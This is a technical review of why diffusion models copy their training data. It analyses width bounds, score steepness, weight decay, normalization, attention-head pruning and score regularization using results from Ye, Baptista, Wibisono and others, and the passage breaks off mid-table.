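$$W_{\text{empirical}}=\tilde O\big(n\,\log^3\tfrac1\epsilon\big),\qquad W_{\text{true}}=\tilde O\big(\epsilon^{-d/2\beta}\,\log^7\tfrac1\epsilon\big).$$

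The number $\beta$ measures how smooth the data density is, and is roughly the number of times the density can be differentiated. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and further logarithmic factors. Both depths grow only as powers of $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The factor $n$ comes from how Ye and colleagues build the copying network. The empirical score is a ratio of two sums, each with one term per training example. They give each example its own small sub-network, which measures the distance from $z$ to that example and approximates the exponential of its square by a polynomial. The sub-networks run in parallel, and later layers add their outputs into the two sums and divide. Trained networks may store data in a similar way. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU denoiser that memorizes holds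 the raw training examples in its weights.

In both the preprint and the published version, the abstract states that copying "requires network size to scale with sample size". Theorem 5.1 does not prove this, because it shows only that a network of a certain size is enough. That puts an upper limit on the size needed, but proving that a narrow network cannot copy would require a lower limit.

Even a comparison of the two upper limits can favour copying. In one of their experiments, Ye and colleagues train on 3,200 points in 32 dimensions. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and the logarithms left out, the width for the true score depends heavily on the assumed smoothness:

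| Smoothness β | Width for the true score | Width for the empirical score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000,000 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 10 | 3,200 |

At $\beta=2$, the bound for the true score is about 30,000 times as large as the bound for copying. The theorem allows a squared error of $\epsilon/\sigma_t^4$ for the empirical score but only $\epsilon/\sigma_t^2$ for the true score, which is 100 times stricter at $\sigma_t=0.1$.

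The theorem does show that, for a fixed data distribution and tolerance, the width bound for the true score does not depend on $n$, while the bound for the copying network grows in proportion to it. The true score therefore has the smaller bound when there is enough data, though at $\beta=2$ that takes more than 100 million examples. For some distributions, far fewer are enough. The experimental data are a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters of equal spread. The true score of such a mixture has the same form as the empirical score, with eight cluster centres in place of 3,200 training points, so the same construction needs eight sub-networks instead of 3,200.

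Part of the missing lower limit comes from the information that a copying network has to store. Storing a point from a 32-dimensional standard normal distribution with a squared error of 0.1 takes about 130 bits, or roughly four 32-bit weights. Copying 3,200 such points therefore takes at least about 12,000 weights, and this minimum grows in proportion to $n$.

However, the minimum applies to the number of weights, not the width. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, the width may need to grow only as $\sqrt n$ at a fixed depth. For example, four layers of 55 units would hold 12,000 weights. The construction in Theorem 5.1 has a width proportional to $n$ because most of its possible connections are zero. The width could even stay fixed, since a deep network can process the training examples one at a time and carry the running sums forward.

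In the width experiments of Gu and colleagues, the largest training set that a U-Net could copy grew almost in proportion to its number of parameters, which suggests that copying is limited by the number of weights rather than by width itself. A network too small to store the whole training set may still copy part of it. Buchanan et al. analyse memorizing models with too few parameters for full copying, and show that beyond a critical size these models reach a lower training loss than a model that generalizes perfectly.

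### How steep the empirical score is

Weight decay enters the theory through steepness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output changes with its input. For the empirical score, Ye and colleagues compute the rate of change at each point as

$$\nabla^2\log\hat p_t(z)=-\frac{I}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^4}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid z],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid z]$ is the covariance of the training examples under the softmax weights at $z$. Close to a training example, one weight is nearly 1, the covariance vanishes, and the score has a slope of $-1/\sigma_t^2$. Halfway between two neighbours, each has about half the weight, and a small step in either direction shifts most of it to one of them. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest training examples, the Lipschitz constant $C_t$ satisfies

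$$C_t\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha_t^2\,\Delta^2}{16\,\sigma_t^4}-\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

With $\Delta=1$, $\sigma_t=0.1$ and $\alpha_t^2=0.99$, the first term is 619 and the second is 100, so the steepness is at least 519. For two training points, the exact steepness is 2,375. The bound requires that the examples not be too numerous for their spacing, but these numbers allow up to about 100 billion examples. At $\sigma_t=0.01$, the bound rises to 6.2 million. By contrast, the score of a standard normal distribution has a steepness of 1 at every noise level.

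Wu and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They measure how much the slope of a one-dimensional score varies between the training points, and prove that for the empirical score this variation grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^4$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. Trained networks do not seem to match the empirical score fully. *On the Discrepancy and Connection Between Memorization and Generation in Diffusion Models* compares trained scores with the exact formula and reports that the trained scores are smoother.

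A network can copy without being this steep, because the steepest points hardly affect the training loss. In the example with $\sigma_t=0.1$, the midpoint lies about five noise widths from either training point, and noise along the connecting line moves an example that far only about once in three million draws. A network could match the empirical score only within three noise widths of each training point and connect the two pieces with a straight line. Its score would then rise from $-30$ to $+30$ over a distance of about 0.4, a slope of roughly 150 instead of 2,375. At $\sigma_t=0.01$, such a network is steepest next to the training points, where its slope is 10,000, far below the bound of 6.2 million for the exact score. This agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose lower limit for networks that merely reach a low loss grows as $1/\sigma^2$ rather than $1/\sigma^4$.

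The true score can also be steep. For Gaussian data whose smallest variance in any direction is $\lambda_{\min}$, Ye and colleagues give its steepness as $1/(\sigma_t^2+\alpha_t^2\lambda_{\min})$. The value of 1 applies when the data vary equally in all directions, but photographs vary far less in some directions than in others. If the smallest variance is 0.0001, the true score's steepness is 99 at a noise level of 0.1, not far below the 150 that was enough for copying. The true score is steep only in directions where the data vary little, while the empirical score is also steep between neighbouring examples. Weight decay penalises both kinds of steepness, so it may damage the fit before it prevents copying.

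### How small weights limit steepness

A ReLU layer with weight matrix $A$ can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A network of $L$ layers can stretch it by at most the product of these norms. A set of positive numbers with a fixed product has its smallest sum when all of them are equal, so a network with steepness $C$ must satisfy

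$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|A_l\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\,C^{2/L}.$$

The left side is the quantity that an L2 penalty adds to the loss, up to a factor of $\lambda/2$. With four layers and a steepness of 519, it must be at least $4\sqrt{519}$, or about 91. The minimum falls quickly as layers are added:

| Layers | Steepness 519 (copying, σ = 0.1) | Steepness 6.2 million (copying, σ = 0.01) | Steepness 1 (standard normal) |
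|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,038 | 12,500,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 91 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 8 | 38 | 400 | 8 |
| 12 | 34 | 163 | 12 |

A two-layer network needs 519 times as much squared weight for the copying score at $\sigma_t=0.1$ as for the standard normal score, but a twelve-layer network needs less than three times as much. Residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, reduce the weight needed for a steep network even further, because twenty blocks that each stretch distances by 37% together stretch them by a factor of 519. Image U-Nets are deep and contain many such blocks, so the inequality restricts them much less than the small networks of the theory.

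Ordinary networks also start far above these minimums. A common initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight in a layer of width $W$ a variance of $2/W$. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has a squared norm of about 2,000, while all four layers together need only 91 for a steepness of 519. The gap is this large because the Frobenius norm adds up the weights in every direction, whereas a network can be steep with large weights in only one. Weight decay would have to remove over 95% of that layer's squared norm before this inequality ruled out copying.

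The penalty must also outweigh the gap in training loss. In one dimension, with standard normal data and a noise level of 0.1, the empirical score has a training loss 99 lower than the true score. If two four-layer networks represented the two scores with the smallest weights in the table, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ would be only $0.05\times(91-4)$, or about 4.4, higher for the copying network, so its total loss would still be lower. Real networks need more weight than these minimums, so this does not prove that decay of 0.1 fails, but it does show that the steepness argument alone cannot determine which coefficient will work.

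### Scaling the output replaces large weights

The calculation above assumes that the network outputs the score itself, and most diffusion models do not work this way. If the network predicts the noise, the sampler divides its output by $-\sigma_t$ to get the score. If it predicts the clean example $D(z)$, the score is $(\alpha_t D(z)-z)/\sigma_t^2$. In both cases a fixed factor outside the network supplies much of the steepness, and weight decay has no influence on that factor. For a four-layer network at a noise level of 0.1, a score with a steepness of 519 requires the following:

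| Network output | Steepness for copying | Smallest squared weight norm | Steepness for a standard normal | Smallest squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 519 | 91 | 1 | 4 |
| Noise | 52 | 29 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Clean example | 6.2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Approximate copying can require a slope barely steeper than correct prediction does. To copy, a network that predicts clean examples has to return the same training example for every input near that example and switch to the next one somewhere in between. At a noise level of 0.01, with training points at distance 1 and a match out to three noise widths, the output has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.94, a slope of 1.06. The correct prediction for standard normal data has a slope of almost exactly 1, so at that noise level no practical limit on steepness could block copying without also distorting correct prediction.

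Marion and Wu use another common form, rectified flow, in which the network predicts the difference between the noise and the clean example. That output contains one factor of $1/\sigma_t$, so the network must be about as steep as one that predicts the noise. The form of the output could therefore change how well a given weight decay works, even with the same architecture and data.

### Normalization turns weight decay into a learning rate

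Normalization layers further weaken the link between weights and steepness, because the size of the weights just before them does not affect the network's output. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows that an L2 penalty on these weights therefore does not make the learned function simpler.

Weight decay instead makes these layers train faster, because it shrinks their weights. Halving the weights doubles the output's gradient with respect to them, and each update is also larger relative to the smaller weights. The effective learning rate under plain stochastic gradient descent is therefore $\eta/\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the size of the layer's weights. Adam removes the effect of the gradient's size, so its effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|$.

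Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether this explains why weight decay helps image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent from 73.61% to 77.73%. Nearly all of the gain came from decay on layers followed by normalization, where it cannot restrict the function. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled its weights to the sizes they had in the decayed network. The rescaling does not change any prediction but reproduces the effective learning rate, and it recovered almost all of the improvement.

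Ye and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that weight decay controls steepness, but that paper supports the claim mainly for a different optimiser, K-FAC, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature. Zhang and colleagues found that when they trained with K-FAC, decay approximately penalised the slope of the network's output. For networks with normalization trained by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, they attribute the effect of decay to the learning rate.

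The size of this effect depends on the form of decay. After long training, the shrinkage from decay balances the growth from the updates, and the weights settle at a stable size. For Adam with an L2 penalty, van Laarhoven's derivation gives an effective learning rate proportional to $(\eta^2\lambda)^{1/3}$, although the printed formula mistakenly puts $\lambda$ in the denominator. For AdamW, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds relative updates proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ and describes decay as primarily a "secondary learning rate hyperparameter". Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold therefore raises the effective rate about 4.6 times for Adam with an L2 penalty and 10 times for AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives the same kind of balance for a wider class of optimisers with decoupled decay.

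AdamW also drives all normalized layers towards the same ratio of gradient size to weight size, while Adam with a penalty does not, according to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025). With the penalty, one coefficient can therefore produce quite different effective rates in different layers. Gu and colleagues probably used the penalty to train their CIFAR-10 networks.

The weights take time to reach the balance. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.0024 and a decay of 0.1. At these settings, the weights turn by about 0.022 radians per step and approach their final size over about 4,200 steps. At the lower learning rate of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the same decoupled decay would turn them by only about 0.006 radians per step, and they would need most of a run on 1,000 pictures to reach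 the balance.

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* points out that the theory is exact only for layers followed immediately by normalization, and that most layers in the language model Llama 3 are not. A diffusion model's last layer usually has no normalization after it either, because its output has to match the scale of the target. Decay on that layer therefore restricts the function directly. Strong decay could reduce copying just by making the output too small, which would also damage the images.

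### Whether a higher learning rate reduces copying

If weight decay mostly raises the effective learning rate, it could reduce copying, because Wu and colleagues prove that a large rate can prevent a network from converging to the empirical score. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot stay in a minimum where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step then overshoots by more than the last. Fitting the empirical score at low noise requires a minimum this sharply curved, so once $\eta$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$, training ends at some distance from the empirical score. The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks at a fixed noise level.

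The experiments extend to ten training points in the plane. A network trained with a learning rate of 0.05 generated points close to the training data, while one trained with a rate of 2 generated points closer to the target distribution. The network with the smaller rate was trained for proportionally more epochs, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the difference. But a very large rate pushes the network towards a linear score, which can only generate a Gaussian. That suited these experiments because the target was Gaussian, but with photographs it would lose most of the structure in the images.

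On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004 and found that at higher rates, copying began later and the images generated before then were better. But they measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A step at the highest rate therefore counts as 40 times as much time as a step at the lowest, so copying could begin later by this measure but after fewer steps.

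In a network with normalization, weight decay could therefore either increase or reduce copying. A higher effective learning rate may keep training away from the sharp minimum, but it also speeds up training towards the point where copying begins. In one of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained without decay, growing weights cut the effective rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. If a diffusion model slowed down in the same way, its training might end before copying began, and adding mild weight decay could then make it copy more. To separate the two effects, one could repeat Zhang and colleagues' rescaling test on a diffusion model and record when copying starts.

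## Width and weight decay on Gaussian mixtures, with plentiful and scarce data

In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Ye and colleagues prove theorems about width and weight decay and also test both on artificial data. The data come from a known formula, so one can compare a trained model with the exact distribution it should have learned. The FIDs in Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments did not allow this comparison.

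### Eight clusters with a known density

The data come from eight equally likely Gaussian clusters with random centres:

$$p(x)=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathcal N\big(x;\mu^{(k)},I_d\big),\qquad \mu^{(k)}\sim\mathcal N(0,4I_d).$$

Ye and colleagues set the dimension $d$ to 32 when they compare network sizes. They do not state it for the experiments on width and weight decay, so the calculations below assume 32 there too. With this dimension, two cluster centres are typically about 16 apart and two points from the same cluster about 8 apart, so the clusters hardly overlap. Ye and colleagues count copies by the usual one-third rule.

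They measure fit by the mean log-likelihood, where higher is better, but do not say whether this is the log-density of generated points under the true mixture or of fresh data under the trained model. Only the second would heavily penalize copying the training data. Fresh points have an average log-density of about $-47.5$ under the true mixture. The training examples are also draws from the mixture, so a model that only returned copies would score within about 0.1 of that value on the first definition. On the second, a model that puts all its probability within about 0.1 of the training examples would score below $-1{,}000$, because with 3,200 training examples, a fresh point lies more than 5 units from the nearest one.

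Ye and colleagues report that heavy copying came with a severe loss of likelihood, so they probably used the second definition. Under that definition, log-likelihood is a better measure than an FID computed against the training subset, because that FID improves with copying. Log-likelihood also needs no pretrained image classifier, and its best achievable value is known.

However, log-likelihood penalises copying much more than blurring. A single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would miss the clusters entirely but still score about $-55$, only 7.5 below the true distribution. When weight decay turns a copying model into one with a much higher likelihood, the new model may therefore still be a crude fit, and only the gap between its score and the true distribution's $-47.5$ would show how good it is.

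### Larger networks copy more

With the dimension fixed at 32, Ye and colleagues found that larger networks copied more and that more training data reduced copying. The networks had 24,000 to 44 million parameters and the training sets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples, according to a summary of *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*. In an illustration with four clusters in the plane, the smallest network failed to capture the distribution, larger ones partly captured it, and the largest reproduced training points.

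Buchanan et al. found a more abrupt version of the same change, also on Gaussian mixtures. Their model is a mixture too, and its size is the number of adjustable centres. It can represent the real distribution with one centre per true cluster, and can copy the whole training set with one per training example. As they added centres, the share of generated samples that were copies jumped to nearly 100%.

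Ye and colleagues also trained a network with 12 million parameters on data of different dimensions, and it copied less in higher dimensions. Their theory partly suggests the opposite, because the gap in training loss that favours copying grows with the dimension. But each example also contains more numbers to reproduce, which makes copying harder, and this seems to have outweighed the larger gap in this experiment.

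### The best settings depend on the amount of data

Ye and colleagues trained networks of different widths at a fixed depth in one experiment and varied the weight decay at a fixed width in another. They ran each experiment with both 10,000 and 3,200 training examples.

With 10,000 examples, copying was less likely. Wider networks had a higher log-likelihood, and strong weight decay lowered it. A wide network with little decay would therefore be best with this much data.

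With 3,200 examples, however, wide networks and networks with light weight decay copied heavily and had a much lower log-likelihood. Either an intermediate width or a suitable amount of decay prevented copying and improved the log-likelihood. This is the clearest evidence so far that either setting can both reduce copying and improve the fit. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the weight decay values that nearly eliminated copying also made the FID several times worse.

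The two improvements are not independent evidence, though. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues) describes generalization and memorization in diffusion models as mutually exclusive. If the log-likelihood is computed on fresh data, a model that almost always copies its training data must score badly, and nearly any change that stops the copying will raise the score. The harm from strong decay with 10,000 examples is more informative, because it shows that the score also falls when a model is too restricted.

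The 3,200 examples contained nearly all the information needed to generalize. They give about 400 points per cluster, enough to locate each centre to within about 0.3. Someone who knew that the data came from eight Gaussians of equal spread could fit the centres directly and lose only about 0.04 in mean log-likelihood compared with the true distribution. The wide networks still copied the examples because their flexibility allowed it.

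The text of the paper leaves out several details that someone would need to reuse the result:

- It describes the decay as light, proper or strong, without giving coefficients.
- It does not name the optimiser for these runs, so the decay could be decoupled or a penalty in the loss.
- It does not say how many random seeds the results cover.

Ye and colleagues also did not vary width and weight decay together, so we do not know whether a wide network with the right decay fits better than a narrower one without decay, or whether a network of suitable width needs any decay at all. This matters for model design because a wide network is useful when data are plentiful, and decay might keep it from memorizing when data are scarce.

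### Why the best setting moves

In 32 dimensions, storing the training set exactly takes 102,400 numbers for 3,200 examples and 320,000 for 10,000, while storing the eight centres of the true distribution takes 256 in both cases. With more data, a larger range of network widths can therefore fit the distribution but not the training set. Within that range, a wider network can approximate the true score more closely, which probably explains why width helped with 10,000 examples.

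Weight decay involves a similar trade-off. It adds error by pulling the network away from the best fit, but it also makes the network less sensitive to which examples are in the training set. More data reduces that sensitivity anyway, while the error from decay remains.

Estimating a single number shows the effect. Suppose we estimate a mean $\mu$ from $n$ observations with variance $s^2$, by choosing the $m$ that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda m^2$. The expected squared error of the estimate is smallest at

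$$\lambda=\frac{s^2}{n\,\mu^2}.$$

Going from 3,200 to 10,000 observations divides the best coefficient by about three. The coefficient that suited the smaller set would then be too large and do worse than the new optimum. The exact rate may not hold for a neural network, but Ye and colleagues found a change in the same direction.

The length of training could also explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues do not say whether they held the number of steps or the number of passes over the data constant. If all runs had the same number of steps, each of the 3,200 examples appeared about three times as often as each of the 10,000, giving the network more opportunity to fit individual examples. If all runs had the same number of passes, those on 10,000 examples had about three times as many steps, so decoupled decay had more time to shrink the weights.

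The shift also appears with photographs, at least for width. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* compares U-Nets trained on 32,768 and on 8,192 small pictures of faces, with a noisy version of each picture as an extra input. At the smallest width, 16 channels, and an input noise level of 0.4, the share of copies was zero with the larger set and 69% with the smaller one. At widths of 32 and above, the models trained on the smaller set memorized at all three noise levels tested. However, every model trained for 200,000 steps, so each picture in the smaller set also appeared four times as often.

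The Gaussian mixture is an unusually favourable case for weight decay because its clusters vary equally in every direction. Photographs vary more in some directions than in others, and their true score is itself steep, so there may be no level of decay that separates it from the empirical score as cleanly as on the mixture. Ye and colleagues also do not report how steep their trained networks were, so the results agree with their explanation but do not test it directly.

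### Removing attention heads after training

For images, Ye and colleagues tried to reduce capacity differently, by training a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and then removing some of its attention heads. A diffusion transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads are parallel units that combine information from different patches. The network had 12 layers with six heads each and a width (hidden dimension) of 384. They trained it for 100,000 steps without weight decay.

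To decide which heads to remove, they multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, equal to 1 for an active head and 0 for a removed one. A head's importance is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its mask,

$$I^{(h)}\propto\mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|,$$

scaled so that the squared scores in each layer sum to one. The average runs over training images and noise levels, with more weight on low noise, where copying happens. They removed the heads with the lowest scores, 20% or 40% of the total, and trained the remaining network for another 5,000 steps. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random.

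They generated 50,000 images per model and measured copying, FID, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. The values are averages over five runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Memorization ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.08 | 73.82% | 15.47 |
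| 20% removed by importance | 0.33 | 0.12 | 68.58% | 15.07 |
| 20% removed at random | 0.30 | 0.09 | 66.87% | 17.14 |
| 40% removed by importance | 0.25 | 0.08 | 58.63% | 16.53 |
| 40% removed at random | 0.24 | 0.06 | 55.72% | 20.16 |

Removing the least important 20% of heads lowered the share of copies by only about five percentage points, and more than two thirds of the output was still copies. Removing 20% at random lowered the share slightly further, to 66.87%, but gave a worse FID. The pattern was the same at 40%. Recall rose from 0.08 to 0.12 with the least important 20% removed, which suggests more varied images, but it was back at 0.08 with 40% removed. Part of the fall in precision may be harmless, because copies of training images raise precision.

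Choosing which heads to remove by importance gave a better trade-off between copying and FID than choosing at random, although it reduced copying less per head removed. Removing 40% of heads by importance gave fewer copies than removing 20% at random (58.63% against 66.87%) and a slightly better FID (16.53 against 17.14).

Random removal may have reduced copying more because the score-based method keeps the heads that contribute most to fitting the training set. The score measures how much each head matters to the training loss at low noise, and the function that minimises this loss copies the training data. Random removal takes out some heads that the method would keep, which damages the copies along with the rest of the output.

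The cut in capacity was also small. In the standard design of a diffusion transformer, the attention heads hold about 22% of the weights in each layer, so removing 20% of the heads removes about 4% of the layer's weights, and removing 40% removes about 9%. Ye and colleagues removed heads only after the network had learned to copy, and they did not test a transformer that was narrow from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much a narrower network would have copied after the same training. They trained the original network with zero weight decay, so the experiment also offers no evidence about decay. The main evidence about decay on images in this setting is still the seven coefficients that Gu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

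*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also found that random pruning sometimes reduced copying more than targeted pruning in language models. Removing attention heads that were redundant for a language benchmark substantially reduced the number of training sequences each model could reproduce. Because different sets of heads could be removed with similar results, the study concludes that memorization is spread across the attention mechanism. It also warns that a low count alone does not justify a method, since a badly damaged model would also reproduce few training sequences.

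Text-to-image models may be different. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) links copying to a small number of heads in the early layers that connect the prompt to the image. It reports that suppressing only the prompt-specific part of those heads' output reduces copying while preserving image quality. This method weakens the prompt's ability to retrieve a stored picture but leaves the network's size almost unchanged, so its success provides little evidence about whether a smaller network would store fewer pictures.

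## Penalising the score directly instead of the weights

Weight decay acts on the score only indirectly, and normalization and depth weaken the connection further. Penalising the score itself avoids both problems. Baptista (2026), in *Dynamics and Memorization Behaviour of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, presents joint work from 2025 with Dasgupta, Kovachki, Oberai and Stuart that compares two such penalties with narrow networks and short training. Most of their experiments use 20 training points from a standard normal distribution in the plane. With so few points, they can compute the empirical score exactly and penalise it without training a network.

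### How the empirical score captures a trajectory

Let $D(z)$ be the softmax-weighted average of the training examples at a noisy point $z$, and let $\alpha_t=1$. The deterministic sampler then follows

$$\frac{dz}{d\log\sigma}=z-D(z),$$

so as the noise $\sigma$ falls, $z$ moves towards $D(z)$, which at low noise depends on which example is nearest. Each training example has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to it than to any other example. Baptista and colleagues prove that once the noise is low enough, a trajectory that is a fixed margin inside a cell cannot leave it, because all along the edge of that inner region the sampler moves inwards. From then on $D(z)$ is almost exactly the training example, and the distance to it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, whatever the data.

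The theorem allows one exception, a trajectory that ends on a boundary between cells. With training points at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, every point on the vertical axis is equally far from both, and a trajectory that starts there ends at the origin. The paper conjectures that a trajectory with a random start has zero probability of ending on a boundary, and its simulations are consistent with this.

### Shrinking the score

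The simplest penalty, known as Tikhonov regularization, adds $\lambda$ times the squared size of the score to the loss. At each input $z$ the best output minimises

$$\|s-s^*(z)\|^2+\lambda\|s\|^2 ,$$

where $s^*$ is the empirical score. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s-s^*+\lambda s=0$, so $s=s^*/(1+\lambda)$. The result is shorter than the empirical score but has the same direction.

A constant $\lambda$ therefore only delays copying. Once a trajectory enters a cell for good, its distance to that cell's training example shrinks like $\sigma^{1/(1+\lambda)}$ instead of $\sigma$. With $\lambda=1$, lowering the noise from 1 to 0.0001 reduces the distance by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, but the distance still reaches zero when the noise does.

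Baptista and colleagues avoid this by letting the penalty grow as the noise falls, with $\lambda=c/\sigma^2$. The regularized score is

$$s_{\text{reg}}(z)=\frac{D(z)-z}{\sigma^2+c},$$

which stays bounded as the noise vanishes, although it still points at the training example. The distance now shrinks like $\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$ and stops shrinking when the noise is well below $\sqrt c$. For small $c$, the output is roughly a training example plus leftover Gaussian noise of size $\sqrt c$, much as if the sampler had stopped early.

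They count a sample as a copy if it lies within 0.01 of a training point. If leftover noise were the only effect of the penalty, the share of copies in the plane would be $1-\exp(-0.01^2/2c)$:

| Penalty c | Leftover noise √c | Expected share of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The experiment fits this pattern. All samples collapsed onto the training points at $c=0.00001$, and a plot for $c=0.0001$ shows the samples still on those points. At $c=0.01$ and above, most samples stayed well away from them.

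The penalty can bring the share of copies close to zero even if the model generates nothing new. Baptista and colleagues acknowledge that preventing collapse does not necessarily produce novel content, and they do not measure how well the samples fit the normal distribution. The one-third test for images has the same weakness, because a training image with added noise stops counting as a copy once the noise's length exceeds about 35% of the distance to the nearest other training image, even though the underlying picture is unchanged.

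### An estimator that improves with more data

The second penalty comes from Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, who wanted an estimate that approaches the true score as the dataset grows. They start from a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate a density from examples. It places a small Gaussian on each example and averages them into a density $\hat p_h$, where the bandwidth $h$ is the variance of each Gaussian. Their score estimate is

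$$\hat s(z)=\frac{\nabla\hat p_h(z)}{\max(\hat p_h(z),\,\varepsilon)} .$$

This estimate equals the empirical score at noise level $\sqrt h$ where the density exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. It shrinks towards zero where the density is lower, because a few distant examples provide little information about the true score there.

Choosing $h$ is the usual bandwidth problem. A small $h$ leaves a spike at every training example, while a large one blurs the distribution. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, Wibisono and colleagues bound the error from having few examples by about $1/(nh^{1+d/2})$ and the error from blurring by about $h$. The two are equal at

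$$h=n^{-2/(d+4)},$$

and the total squared error then falls at the same rate. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all distributions with light tails and a score of limited steepness. The threshold matters much less, and they set it to $n^{-2}$.

This rate is very slow in high dimensions. The table leaves out constants, so only the trend is meaningful:

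| Dimensions | Bandwidth h with 1,000 examples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 8 times |
| 32 | 0.68 | 262,144 times |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 0.996 | about 10⁴⁶³ times |

Drawing a sample from a kernel density estimate means picking a training example and adding noise of variance $h$. For images, the recommended bandwidth would add so much noise that it hid the training image, and a much smaller one would return the image almost unchanged. Good image models must therefore use some structure in photographs that a Gaussian around each example does not capture. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same correspondence between noise level and bandwidth, and argues that dense regions of the data are well approximated while single examples dominate sparse ones.

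Baptista and colleagues test only part of this method. They apply the threshold at every noise level but let the noise, and with it the bandwidth, fall to zero. Their threshold $c$ applies to the sum of the unnormalised softmax weights, $\sum_n\exp(-\|z-x_n\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is about 1 at an isolated training example. The pull towards that example has full strength within a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/c)}$ and fades quickly beyond it. In two dimensions, Gaussian noise puts a point outside this radius with probability $c$, so about 99% of samples should still end at a training point for $c=0.01$, and about 90% for $c=0.1$. At $c=1$ the radius is zero. They tried these three values and found less collapse as $c$ increased. Because they used only 20 data points throughout, the experiment does not show whether the samples approach the true distribution as the dataset grows.

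### Narrow networks and short training

Baptista and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden ReLU layers on the same 20 points, using Adam and no weight decay. In one experiment, they trained networks of width 8, 32 and 128 for 200,000 epochs each, and the wider networks produced samples closer to the training points. In another, they fixed the width at 256 and trained for between 5,000 and 300,000 epochs. Longer training also brought samples closer to the training points.

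They measured copying as the share of samples within 0.1 of a training point. About 5% of fresh draws from the true distribution would pass this test by chance, so a share near 5% would be ideal. They give no measure of fit for these networks either, so although a width of 8 clearly reduced copying, the samples may or may not have been closer to a normal distribution.

Lack of storage probably does not explain why the narrowest network copied less. That network has 508 parameters for a training set of 40 numbers, or about 13 per number. The CIFAR-10 U-Nets of Gu and colleagues copied nearly everything at a similar ratio. A narrow ReLU network may have too few bends to follow the abrupt changes between 20 cells, or it may need longer training.

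Networks trained to predict the noise copied more at every width and training time than networks trained to output the score directly. The sampler divides the predicted noise by $\sigma$, so this result supports the argument that a fixed scaling factor outside the network can provide much of the steepness that copying requires.

The image experiments used U-Nets trained on two pictures, each showing a white square on a black background. The six networks differed in their number of channels and had from 57,017 to 55,725,825 parameters. With so little data, every network eventually copied the training images perfectly, and wider ones did so sooner.

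### Why a penalty on weights can smooth the score

The Tikhonov penalty has a separate solution at every input, so it passes no information from one input to another. A penalty on weights is different, because each weight affects the output at many inputs. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works this out for a two-layer ReLU network with a single input. For such a network, weight decay is essentially a penalty on

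$$\int|f''(z)|\,dz ,$$

the total amount by which the slope of the function changes. Straight stretches cost nothing, so the cheapest way to reduce the penalty is to straighten the steep jump between training points.

In the example with training points at $-1$ and $+1$ and a noise level of 0.2, the empirical score has a total bending of 1,250. A function that matches it within three noise widths of each point and runs straight in between has a total bending of only 125. Dividing the whole score by 10, as a Tikhonov penalty with $\lambda=9$ does, achieves the same reduction but gives a very different function:

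| Score | Total bending | Pull at z = 0.1 | Pull at z = 0.9 |
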